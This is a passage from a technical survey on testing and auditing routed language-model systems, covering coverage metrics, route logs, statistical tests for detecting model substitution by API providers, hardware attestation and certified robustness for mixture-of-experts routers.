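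*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, compared projects instead of suites for one program and reached a result more favourable to coverage. Across 250 Java projects, statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch or path coverage did, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction. This comparison is closer to developers' situation because they usually have a single suite to judge.

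Holmes later co-wrote a critique of the fixed-size method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It points out that developers don't pick a fixed number of tests at random, and shows that correlations can look weak for purely statistical reasons. For one real fault, 23 of 6,068 tests detected it, so a random tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time. With so few suites missing the fault, even a perfect measure could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. This statistical objection applies more to later studies that scored suites on a single fault than to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

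Chen and colleagues then tested coverage as a way to choose tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they picked developers' tests in random order and kept only those that covered something new. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Once a suite had covered everything it could, adding tests that killed new mutants worked best. Coverage can therefore help a tester choose tests even if it is a poor way to rank random suites.

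The paper also proposes a simpler measure, probabilistic coupling, which is the chance that a test detects a given fault if it meets a given obligation:

$$P(\text{test detects fault } f \mid \text{test meets obligation } g)$$

Suppose 50 of an assistant's tests run the reasoning model, 25 of those also search the documents, and 5 of the 25 expose the fault that cuts off long queries. The coupling is 5/50, or 10%, for the obligation "run the reasoning model" and 5/25, or 20%, for the obligation "run the reasoning model and search the documents". A test that meets the second obligation is twice as likely to expose the fault, but a suite with only one such test still has an 80% chance of missing it.

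### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because the same code runs on every input and the learned weights determine the result. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, notes that one random input can be enough for 100% code coverage. In 2017, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. If *N* is the set of neurons, *X* the test suite and *t* a chosen threshold, neuron coverage is

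$$\mathrm{NC}(X) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in X\}|}{|N|}$$

where out(*n*, *x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*. Suppose a network has four neurons, with activations of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 on one input and 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 on another. With a threshold of 0.5, the two inputs cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.25 they cover all four, although the tests are the same.

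*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens this criterion to statement coverage, so its counterpart in a mixture-of-experts model is running every expert at least once.

*DeepXplore* showed that neuron coverage varies even when code coverage stays the same. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Neuron coverage is therefore more sensitive than code coverage, but it doesn't necessarily predict faults better. The *DeepXplore* tool searched for inputs that made several networks disagree while also trying to activate new neurons, so either goal could explain why it found errors.

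*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage testing finds faults mostly because it searches for errors. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) appeared throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up. A tool that searches for them can therefore find them whether or not it raises coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

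Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* To raise coverage deliberately, they added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded inputs for activating more neurons. Test suites with higher coverage generally found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and produced a less balanced range of predictions. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore doubt that neuron coverage is a meaningful goal for generating tests.

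Defenders of coverage have mostly responded with better criteria. For example, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, account for each neuron's importance to the network's decisions and report that this helps to judge how varied a test set is. Other criteria count how many sections of a neuron's usual range the tests reach, or how often the tests push the neuron outside that range. Most of this work used image classifiers, so it provides little evidence about language models.

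### Coverage criteria for language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven such criteria on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. None was an MoE. The failures were mostly wrong classifications, such as a misjudged sentiment or news topic, after small changes to the text.

Ren and colleagues began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered versions that left the model's answer unchanged or 5,000 that made it wrong. If a criterion responds to errors, the second set should raise coverage more. The table gives the coverage increases, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama 2.

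| What the criterion counts | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with activation above 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Sections reached, out of 100 per neuron | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neurons above their highest value in training | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal links between neurons | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The harmless changes account for nearly all of the increases in the third row. Across all criteria and types of model, the errors added an average of about 0.2 percentage points according to the paper's table, or 0.3 according to its text. Several of these differences are statistically significant, so the criteria do respond to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to tell whether a suite contains any.

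The criteria were better at detecting variety. Ren's team compared varied suites with suites made of slightly altered copies of a few texts, and the coverage scores ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 cases. The scores also correctly ranked suites by how balanced their categories were in 30 of 33 cases. A tester who already knows the topics and formats in a suite may learn little more from its neuron coverage.

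The last experiment was closest to real testing. A program generated 10,000 variations from 1,000 texts, either at random or by building on variations that had raised coverage.

| Method | Variations that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by values outside the training range | 1,815 |
| Guided by values above the training maximum | 1,801 |
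| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone could easily be due to chance. All three criteria together produced 29% more errors than random variations did, but measuring coverage took an extra 265 seconds. About 2,900 more random variations would have produced as many errors at the random method's success rate. Coverage guidance therefore saves time only if generating and checking those extra variations takes longer than 265 seconds.

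These results don't apply directly to a mixture-of-experts model. Ren's team averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, so the activations of an expert that ran on one token in a hundred would almost disappear from the average. A coverage criterion for experts would have to record each token's route separately.

### Testing route coverage with planted faults

No published study appears to have tested whether expert coverage or route coverage predicts faults in a language model. Kahani and Bagherzadeh measured which links in agent workflows their tests exercised, but did not compare how well test suites with different coverage detected faults.

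Most research on expert use has concerned training. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a change to an emotion-recognition model that raised the effective number of experts per input from 1.88 to 3.25 without a significant change in accuracy. This result is a reason not to assume that a test suite is better because it runs more experts.

Researchers could test the assumption by planting faults in an open-weight MoE or in a small assistant with a model router:

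1. Run a pool of, say, 20,000 varied prompts through the unchanged system and log every route. The server should add numbers in a fixed order, so that the same prompt always takes the same route.
2. Make copies of the system with one fault each. In one copy, an expert might return zeros on medical text. In another, the document search might cut off queries from the reasoning model only.
3. Confirm each fault with an input written for that purpose. A fault that no prompt in the pool exposes then still counts as missed, instead of dropping out as equivalent.
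4. Draw many suites of 300 prompts from the pool in three ways: at random, by variety of topic and format, and by the number of routes they cover.
5. Compare the share of faults that each kind of suite detects.

The most important comparison is between route-based suites and suites chosen by topic. Ren's results suggest that coverage scores mainly reflect variety, so route-based suites might beat random ones only because their prompts are more varied. If suites chosen by topic did equally well, testers could skip logging routes.

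*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) is a convenient starting point for the MoE version. It has clearly separate subject areas and a reference router that assigns experts to them, so researchers would know which inputs should reach a faulty expert.

The planted faults should include some that affect every route, such as a wrong date in the system prompt. If every fault depended on the route, the experiment would be biased towards route coverage. Researchers should also score each suite twice, once by comparing answers with those of the unchanged system and once with an ordinary grader. The difference would show how many faults the tests triggered but the grader missed.

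Running 200 faulty copies on all 20,000 prompts would take 4 million runs. But a fault confined to one route can't affect prompts that never take that route, so the logs show which runs to skip. If each fault affected a route taken by 1% of the prompts, 40,000 runs would be enough. Faults in the router would need more runs, because they change which routes prompts take.

Suppose a fault shows up in 20% of the requests that take its route. A suite of 300 prompts could test 300 routes once each or 30 routes ten times each.

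| Route's share of traffic | Random suite | One visit per route | Ten visits per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.03% | 2% | 20% | 89% |

The percentages are the chances of detecting the fault. Visiting each route once beats random sampling only for routes with less than about 0.4% of traffic. It does much worse on common routes, because it tests each of them only once in order to reach the rare ones. An experiment that reported only average detection across all faults could make either method look better, depending on how many of the planted faults were on rare routes. Experiments should report detection separately for common and rare routes, and vary the number of visits per route.

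Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Chen and colleagues had access to a public collection of real Java faults. For routed systems, researchers could begin by recreating documented faults, such as the one that sent Claude requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The number of different faults matters more than the number of test suites, because even 10,000 suites can't show how coverage performs in general if they all look for the same 20 faults.

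## Auditing routes from logs and from outside

Experiments with planted faults and audits of systems already in use both need a log of every route. Auditors inside the company may have one. Customers and outside evaluators usually have only their prompts, the answers, and whatever the provider reveals about how it produced them.

### What a route log needs

Auditors can reconstruct a route only if the log records what influenced the router's choice and what happened afterwards, as well as the name of the model that answered.

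| Field | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Router version and its score for each option | Whether the choice was clear or so close that a rewording could change it |
| Version of each component, with the server and chip that ran it | Whether two answers from "the fast model" came from the same system |
| Result of every classifier, even if it let the request through | How close an ordinary request came to a fallback |
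| Each fallback, its cause and its position in the answer | Which model wrote which part |
| Tool calls in order, with arguments and results | Whether a tool received and returned the right data |
| System prompt, earlier messages, account type and sampling settings | Why the same prompt took a different route the next day |

In the example assistant, logged tool calls would reveal the fault that cuts off long queries only if the log included both the query the reasoning model sent and the shorter one the search used. If the log recorded only tool names, the call would look normal.

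The full routing record for an MoE is large. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 384 experts per token, and storing each expert's number and weight takes about 1.1 kilobytes. A 1,000-token answer produces about 1.1 megabytes of routing data, roughly 200 times as much as the text. A developer could log every selection during tests but only a random sample of ordinary traffic.

Such records also contain users' messages and parts of their files. The developer can replace the text with a hash, a short code computed from it, and keep the other fields. An auditor can still count routes and recognise repeated prompts, but can't judge whether an answer was good.

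Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, already records part of this. It logs the model the tester requested, the model that answered, how many requests a fallback served and, for Anthropic's models, the chain of handoffs.

### Finding routes without tests

With these records, an auditor can count how often user requests and tests took each route. The invented figures below cover a month in which the assistant handled a million requests and its developers ran 2,000 tests.

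| Route | Requests | Tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, web | 612,000 | 900 | 9 |
| Fast model, documents | 241,000 | 600 | 6 |
| Reasoning model, web | 98,000 | 310 | 2 |
| Reasoning model, documents | 41,000 | 0 | – |
| Fast model, then fallback, web | 5,600 | 150 | 3 |
| Fast model, then fallback, documents | 2,100 | 0 | – |
| Reasoning model, then fallback, web | 300 | 0 | – |
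| Reasoning model, then fallback, documents | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The tests cover five of the eight routes (63%), which carry 96% of the traffic. The other three routes handled the remaining 43,400 requests and have no tests. The largest of these combines the reasoning model with the document search, and long queries lose their ending on that route.

The table also gives only a range for the overall failure rate. Multiplying each tested route's failure rate by its share of traffic and adding the results gives 0.9%, which would be the overall rate if the untested routes never failed. If they always failed, it would be 5.3%. Sampling error widens this range further.

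A table that ignores component versions can overstate the tested share of traffic. If the developer replaced the reasoning model halfway through the month, after all 310 web tests had run, the new version handled about 49,000 web requests with no web tests. Counting those requests as untested lowers the tested share from 96% to 91%.

### What an API reveals about the model that answered

For outsiders, the nearest thing to a route log is the information that an API returns with each answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, describe what Anthropic's API returns when a developer has set up a fallback and a classifier blocks Fable:

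- `model` names the model that finally answered.
- A `fallback` block marks each point in the answer where one model took over from another.
- `usage.iterations` lists every attempt, with its model and token counts.

Counting fallback blocks and reading the `usage.iterations` field can give very different results. After a fallback, later turns may go straight to Opus 4.8, and those answers contain no fallback block because no switch happened within them. In the earlier example of a 100-question conversation that falls back at the tenth question, an auditor who counted blocks would find one switch, while `usage.iterations` would show that Opus 4.8 handled 91 questions. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend that field, though an entry there shows only that the fallback model ran. A developer also has to check why the response stopped, because the fallback model may refuse too, as Anthropic's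 *Refusals and fallback* explains.

Status codes are also unreliable here. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refused request in a batch has the status "succeeded".

Outsiders can also find out which switches are possible. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5; Opus 4.8 for Opus 5; and Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 5.5. A tester can treat each of these eight switches as a test obligation. Developers can retrieve the list through Anthropic's API, but not through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

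The fallback setting applies only to API calls that include it, so two requests from the same app can follow different rules. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and may omit the setting. A user could then get an answer from Opus 4.8 after typing a question and a refusal after pressing "retry". If several agents work in one session, only the agent that received the refusal switches models. An auditor therefore needs a record of each call, not just each session.

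The documented fields don't include the classifier's score or version, whether a request narrowly passed, or which server and chip handled it. Anthropic supplies the model's name, and the customer also can't verify it from the response. The invisible limits of June 2026 altered Fable without replacing it, so the `model` field would presumably still have shown Fable's name.

### A ledger for expert choices

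Inside an MoE, a log can show which experts ran, but not why the router picked them. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, make part of the reason visible by giving the router a second input. As well as the token's representation *x*, each router reads a state *s*, a list of 128 numbers that the experts never see:

$$z = W_x x + W_s s$$

Here *z* holds the experts' scores. The state starts at zero, and after each layer a small trained component adds a change to it, called a write. The state at layer *L* is the sum of all earlier writes, so its influence on the choice between experts *a* and *b* splits exactly into one contribution per layer:

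$$(w_a - w_b)^\top s_L = \sum_{\ell < L} (w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta s_\ell$$

The vectors *w<sub>a</sub>* and *w<sub>b</sub>* are the rows of *W<sub>s</sub>* for the two experts, and Δ*s*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the write from layer ℓ. For example, an auditor might find that the state put expert 7 ahead of expert 12 by 0.8, with 0.9 coming from layer 2, −0.3 from layer 5 and 0.2 from layer 9. Javat and Kazakov call this breakdown a routing ledger.

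The researchers tested the design on MoEs built from two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, and trained three copies of each. Each layer ran two of 16 selectable experts per token, plus one that always ran. The routers relied heavily on the state. When the researchers removed its contribution to a router's scores, the router picked a different pair of experts in 88% of decisions in the SmolLM2 version and 70% in the Gemma version. More than 90% of the ledger's contributions, measured by absolute value, came from writes older than the latest one, so a record of the previous layer alone would miss most of this history.

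The state added less than 1% to the computation. In the SmolLM2 version, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.19%, and the average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.05 percentage points. Both changes were within limits Javat and Kazakov had set in advance. The Gemma version showed no clear change in perplexity, but its benchmark result was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.66 points to a gain of 1.35.

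The ledger records only the state's influence on the choice, which also depends on the token's ordinary representation. The largest entry is also not always the most important cause. Javat and Kazakov deleted writes one at a time, reran the model and compared the effects with the ledger's entries. The rank correlation between the two was 0.37 for SmolLM2 and 0.82 for Gemma. A method that also measured how sensitive the later choice was to each write reached 0.77 and 0.89. Other methods can trace some of these influences in ordinary MoEs without changing the model.

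A tester can measure coverage with only the list of experts that ran. The ledger could be more useful after a test fails, when a developer wants to know which earlier layers steered a token towards a faulty expert.

### Testing an API from its answers

An outsider who doesn't trust the model's name can compare the API's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They used 25 prompts and drew an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, with the same settings and at most 50 tokens per answer. The similarity *k* of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

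$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

where *y* and *y′* are answers from the trusted copy and *z* and *z′* are answers from the API. If two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 17, the result is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If both sources serve the same model in the same way, the expected result is zero. The auditor repeats the calculation on pairs of samples from the trusted copy to see how large a value chance can produce.

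With a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models they had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise numbers). Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test distinguished every pair in all trials except pairs within the Llama family, where rates were as low as about 75%. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11. If all 31 had served the models as released, the test would have flagged one or two by chance, so most of the 11 probably did differ. The test doesn't show whether the cause was a different model, lower precision or a faulty setting.

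*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One such service sold a model as GPT-5, but its answers on two benchmarks differed from the official model's. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a service is honest, because the result applies only to the samples tested.

### Why a partial switch is harder to detect

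If a provider sends only a share *ε* of requests to a substitute, most of the answers are genuine. The API's answers then follow the mixture *Q* = (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR*, where *P* is the claimed model and *R* the substitute. Since the MMD is a squared distance,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{MMD}(P, R)$$

A 20% switch therefore leaves 4% of the original signal, and a 10% switch leaves 1%. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their quantized versions. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which was no better than its false-alarm rate.

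An auditor can do better by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask an endpoint for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. If the substitute gives a telltale answer with probability *q* and the genuine model almost never does, then the number of queries needed to see at least one with probability 1 − *δ* is

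$$m \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

For *q* = 0.5, a 95% chance of detecting the switch takes 60 queries if it affects 10% of requests and 120 if it affects 5%. When the genuine model also gives the answers that point to a switch fairly often, the auditor has to detect a small rise in their frequency. Halving the share of affected requests then quadruples the number of queries needed instead of doubling it.

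In one experiment on commercial models, the number of queries the audit typically needed doubled each time the share of switched requests halved, from about 8 at 40% to 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. With that many queries, the audit could rank a switched endpoint above an honest one 95% of the time, but this does not measure how often it would detect a switch at a fixed false-alarm rate. The complete audit used 80 queries and detected a 30% switch 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. That result covers 218 of 272 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54, many of them pairs of closely related models, as too hard to distinguish.

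Honest providers also differ from one another in their settings, which makes false alarms more likely. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this by running the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. They send 200 ordinary prompts and score how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

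For each token *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H<sub>t</sub>* is the mean surprisal under the model's predicted probabilities, and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² is the variance. The method adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero. This absorbs shifts that affect the whole batch. The method then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the honest configurations would produce.

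The table gives detection rates for endpoints that claim to serve Qwen3.8-27B, with settings typical of ordinary use.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE from the same family | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

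The last two rows are for the same substitute model, so how a provider serves a model can matter as much as which model it is. Doubling the number of requests didn't help in the last row. False alarms stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. But the audit nearly always flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, so a flag doesn't prove substitution.

With the same allowance for honest variation, an adapted version of Gao's test detected almost none of the 10% switches on short answers. The comparison comes from the company that developed the new method, but the result fits the formula above, under which only 1% of the signal remains.

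With the settings in the table, the audit flags an endpoint only if at least six of 200 answers (3%) are unusual. A switch that affects 0.03% of requests is far below that threshold.

These calculations also assume that the provider picks requests for the substitute at random, but model routers and safety classifiers pick them by content. A request for random digits will probably never trigger a biology fallback, so an audit of such requests could estimate the fallback's share as zero even if every biology question went to another model. An auditor who suspects this should send a separate batch for each topic. If 1% of a mixed batch concerns biology, only two of 200 prompts can reveal the switch, but in a batch of biology questions all 200 can.

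A dishonest provider can exploit the same weakness by recognising likely audit prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe this evasion and conclude that no test based on software alone is reliable against a determined provider. Outsiders can't run their own copy of a closed model, so they have to compare the API's answers with its earlier ones or with those from another endpoint they trust.

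### Ways to verify what a provider serves

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that providers start with a public commitment. It argues that Anthropic's invisible limits showed that a company can publish a standard for its model's behaviour and then depart from it in the deployed system. The same technique could make a model less honest about a sensitive question or bias it towards a government. A company could apply such a change to a single person and withdraw it quickly.

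Forethought, a research organisation, therefore wants companies to pledge not to change answers through undisclosed rules of this kind, and to disclose any other such rules prominently. It also proposes "system specs", which would describe how the whole deployed system should behave, not just the model. Employees could report violations, and third parties should later verify compliance. Testers would have to exercise every conditional rule in a system spec.

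Forethought itself calls the protection from such pledges rather weak, and it doesn't discuss their drawbacks. One is that disclosure also helps attackers, as with Anthropic's visible fallbacks. Another is that verification would reduce privacy, because an auditor would need logs that identify one political party's supporters to rule out that they are treated differently.

Trusted hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of the code it is running. In tests by Cai and colleagues with a small Llama model, using one reduced throughput by 15% for a single request but by 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. With the right settings, it can also keep prompts private from the provider. But to check an attestation, users need to know which software should be running, so the provider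 would have to publish parts of its serving code.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has served Claude on TPUs, so attestation might cover only part of its traffic. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement for attestation within two to three years, but notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. In a routed system, the router and classifiers would also have to run in the protected area. Otherwise the attestation would show which model ran but not whether the published rules had selected it.

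Other methods have different costs:

- **Signed receipts:** *AEX* (2026) has the provider sign each pair of request and answer. This works with closed models and existing APIs, but the signature comes from the party under suspicion. It proves what the provider claimed, not which model ran.
- **Rerunning requests:** In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier reruns the request with the same weights, settings and random seed, and checks whether any difference is small enough to be rounding noise. The verifier needs the weights, which a company may regard as a security risk, and the user's full prompt.
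- **Cryptographic commitments:** Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, attach a tag to the computation that no longer matches if someone tampers with it. For LLaMA2 this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the client didn't have to rerun the model. LLaMA2 has no experts, so the result doesn't show the cost for an MoE.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs:** These can prove that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt. Such systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic. If the real model's rounding leads to a different token, an honest provider can't produce a valid proof.

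### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether answers to the chosen prompts differ from a trusted reference, usually only if the switch affects several percent of them | The cause of a difference, and anything on rare routes |
| Answers and API fields | Which model the provider names for each answer, and how often fallbacks ran | Whether the names are true, and whether the provider altered the named model |
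| Complete route logs | Which routes have traffic, and which of those have tests | Whether the log is accurate, and how untested routes behave |
| Logs, weights and control of the router | Whether logged answers match a rerun, and what happens on routes that no user has taken | Behaviour on inputs that the auditor didn't try |
| Attestation from trusted hardware | Which code and weights ran | Whether that code behaves well, and what happened outside the protected area |

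An auditor with access to logs can check that they are complete by sending unannounced requests from ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the records. If 5% of records were missing at random, 59 such requests would probably reveal the loss. The check fails if the company knows which accounts belong to the auditor, or if it left out only a kind of request that the auditor never sent.

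## Certificates that hold across routes

Even an auditor with complete logs, the weights and control of the router can't be sure how the system will handle untested inputs. A certificate reduces this uncertainty with a proved or statistically bounded claim about a whole set of inputs and routes. Developers can also enforce rules at runtime that limit what a request can do, without predicting its outcome.

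### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | What it covers | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every input in a stated region, including the worst one | An assumption that the deployed system doesn't meet, such as exact arithmetic |
| Statistical bound | The failure rate over inputs that come from the same source as the tests | A change in the inputs, the router or a component |
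| Runtime rule | Every request, but only for events that a monitor can observe | A violation that the monitor misses or catches too late |

For the example assistant, a proof might show that changing up to two words of a given request never alters the answer. A statistical bound might put the failure rate on one route below 1%, with 95% confidence. A runtime rule might stop the document search from opening any file the user has excluded. The proof and the rule hold even when someone deliberately picks the worst input, but the statistical bound applies only to requests from ordinary users.

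### Combining proofs for a router and its components

A proof for a routed system can build on separate proofs for its parts. Suppose the router sends input *x*, and every input closer to *x* than *d<sub>R</sub>*, to component *i*. Suppose also that component *i* gives the same answer to every input closer to *x* than *d<sub>i</sub>*. An input that meets both conditions goes to component *i* and gets the same answer as *x*. The system's answer therefore stays the same within the smaller distance:

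$$d_{\mathrm{system}} = \min(d_R, d_i)$$

The distance can be a number of changed words or a difference between numerical representations, as long as both proofs use the same measure.

The router's distance depends on two quantities. The margin *m* is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant *L* limits how fast scores can change, so that moving the input by a distance *d* changes any score by at most *Ld*. In the worst case, the leading score falls by *Ld* and the runner-up rises by *Ld*, which leaves a gap of *m* − 2*Ld*. The router can't switch while this gap is positive, so

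$$d_R = \frac{m}{2L}$$

Suppose three components score 0.62, 0.50 and 0.30, and *L* is 0.3. The margin between the top two is 0.12, so the router's certified distance is 0.12/(2 × 0.3) = 0.2. Even if the first component has a certified distance of 0.5, the system's certified distance is 0.2.

A proof for a larger distance has to cover every component the router could select, meaning those whose scores are within 2*Ld of the highest. At a distance of 0.3, that range is 0.18, which includes the second component (0.12 behind) but not the third (0.32 behind). If the second component gives the same answer as the first, with a certified distance of 0.35, the system's certified distance rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Without a certificate for the second component, the system's distance stays at 0.2.

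In an MoE layer, the relevant margin is the gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.40, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.09 and two active experts, the gap is 0.01. With the same *L*, the layer keeps its experts only within a distance of about 0.017.

Even then the output can change, because the experts' weights shift with the scores. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) accounts for this by adding a term to the layer's sensitivity. The term grows with how much the weights move and how much the experts' outputs differ. If 0.1 of the weight moves from an expert that outputs 1 to an expert that outputs 3, the layer's output changes by 0.2. If both experts output the same value, moving weight between them doesn't change the layer's output.

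Depth makes such proofs much weaker. If each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of 1.5, 47 layers can stretch it by a factor of about 190 million. To guarantee that the difference stays within 0.2 at layer 48, a tester would have to keep it to about a billionth at the first layer. An early change can also alter a later route, which creates further differences.

Designers can make routers less sensitive by limiting how fast the scores change as the input changes. *L2R* (2026) added a little random noise to the inputs of several routers and checked whether the top expert stayed the same. For one compact router, it stayed the same 67% of the time with unrestricted scores and 98% of the time with a scoring rule that limits their rate of change. Because the noise was random, this result doesn't rule out that an attacker could find a small change that switches the top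 expert.

### Certified results for MoE models

The first certified routed systems were small image classifiers. In 2021, Müller and colleagues proposed a compositional architecture in which a selection network sends each image either to a robust network with a certificate or to a more accurate network without one. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) combined this design with randomized smoothing, which certifies a model from its predictions on many noisy copies of an input. In one configuration, the accurate network alone classified 83.4% of images correctly. When the selection network sent some images to the robust network, accuracy fell to 83.0%, and the choice of the robust network was certified for 16.4% of images at a radius of 0.5. A different threshold raised that share to 41.0% but reduced accuracy to 75.8%.

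In 2023, Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained MoE image classifiers to withstand attacks. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) classifies that work as handling changing routes without giving a guarantee. Its own method aims to provide one for MoE language models that classify text.

CertMoE builds on methods that hide a random 20% of a sentence's words in many copies, classify each copy and take the majority label. Changing a word affects only the copies that still show it, which limits how many votes can change. These methods assume a fixed network, but in two of the MoE models that Wang's team examined, small changes to the input altered the selected experts for more than half of the tokens. CertMoE therefore certifies the routing first:

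1. In each layer, it counts how many of the sentence's tokens use each expert across the masked copies.
2. It puts the most-used experts in a pool, such as 12 of the 60 in Qwen1.5-MoE. It then finds how many words can change before one of the sentence's four main experts could come from outside the pool.
3. It restricts the router to the pool and certifies the label that the restricted model gives.
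4. It reports the smallest of these distances over all the layers and the restricted model.

This is the same composition result, with the pool as the set of reachable components. Wang's team tested three models on 100 positive or negative film-review sentences. They then used three attack programs to look for a label-flipping change within the certified distance. The table compares RanMASK, an existing method, with and without CertMoE.

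| Model (total parameters) | Certified, RanMASK | Certificates broken | Certified, with CertMoE | Certificates broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion) | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion) | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (42 billion) | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

With a second base method, CertMoE certified 22% to 42% of the sentences. One of the broken RanMASK certificates was for the sentence "it is like a poem", whose label flipped when an attack replaced "poem" with "anthology". When Wang's team required Qwen1.5-MoE to keep exactly the same experts, the method certified no sentences.

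Attacks broke fewer certificates, but the results are weaker than a proof. CertMoE allows a 10% chance of error per sentence, so it should produce at most about 10 wrong certificates per 100 sentences on average. When the pool had 24 experts instead of 12, attacks broke 31 of 69 certificates. A valid theorem should hold for any pool size fixed in advance, but here reliability depended on using held-out data to pick a good size. On news articles, attacks also broke 14 of 81 certificates for one combination of model and method.

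One possible reason is that the routing certificate applies to the whole sentence, while the router selects experts for each token separately. In a layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, a 20-token sentence involves 80 selections, four per token. The sentence's four most-used experts could all be in the pool even if one token uses an expert outside it. The original and restricted models would then compute different things, but the proof assumes they are identical. The method also estimates some constants in its formulas from samples, which could add to the errors.

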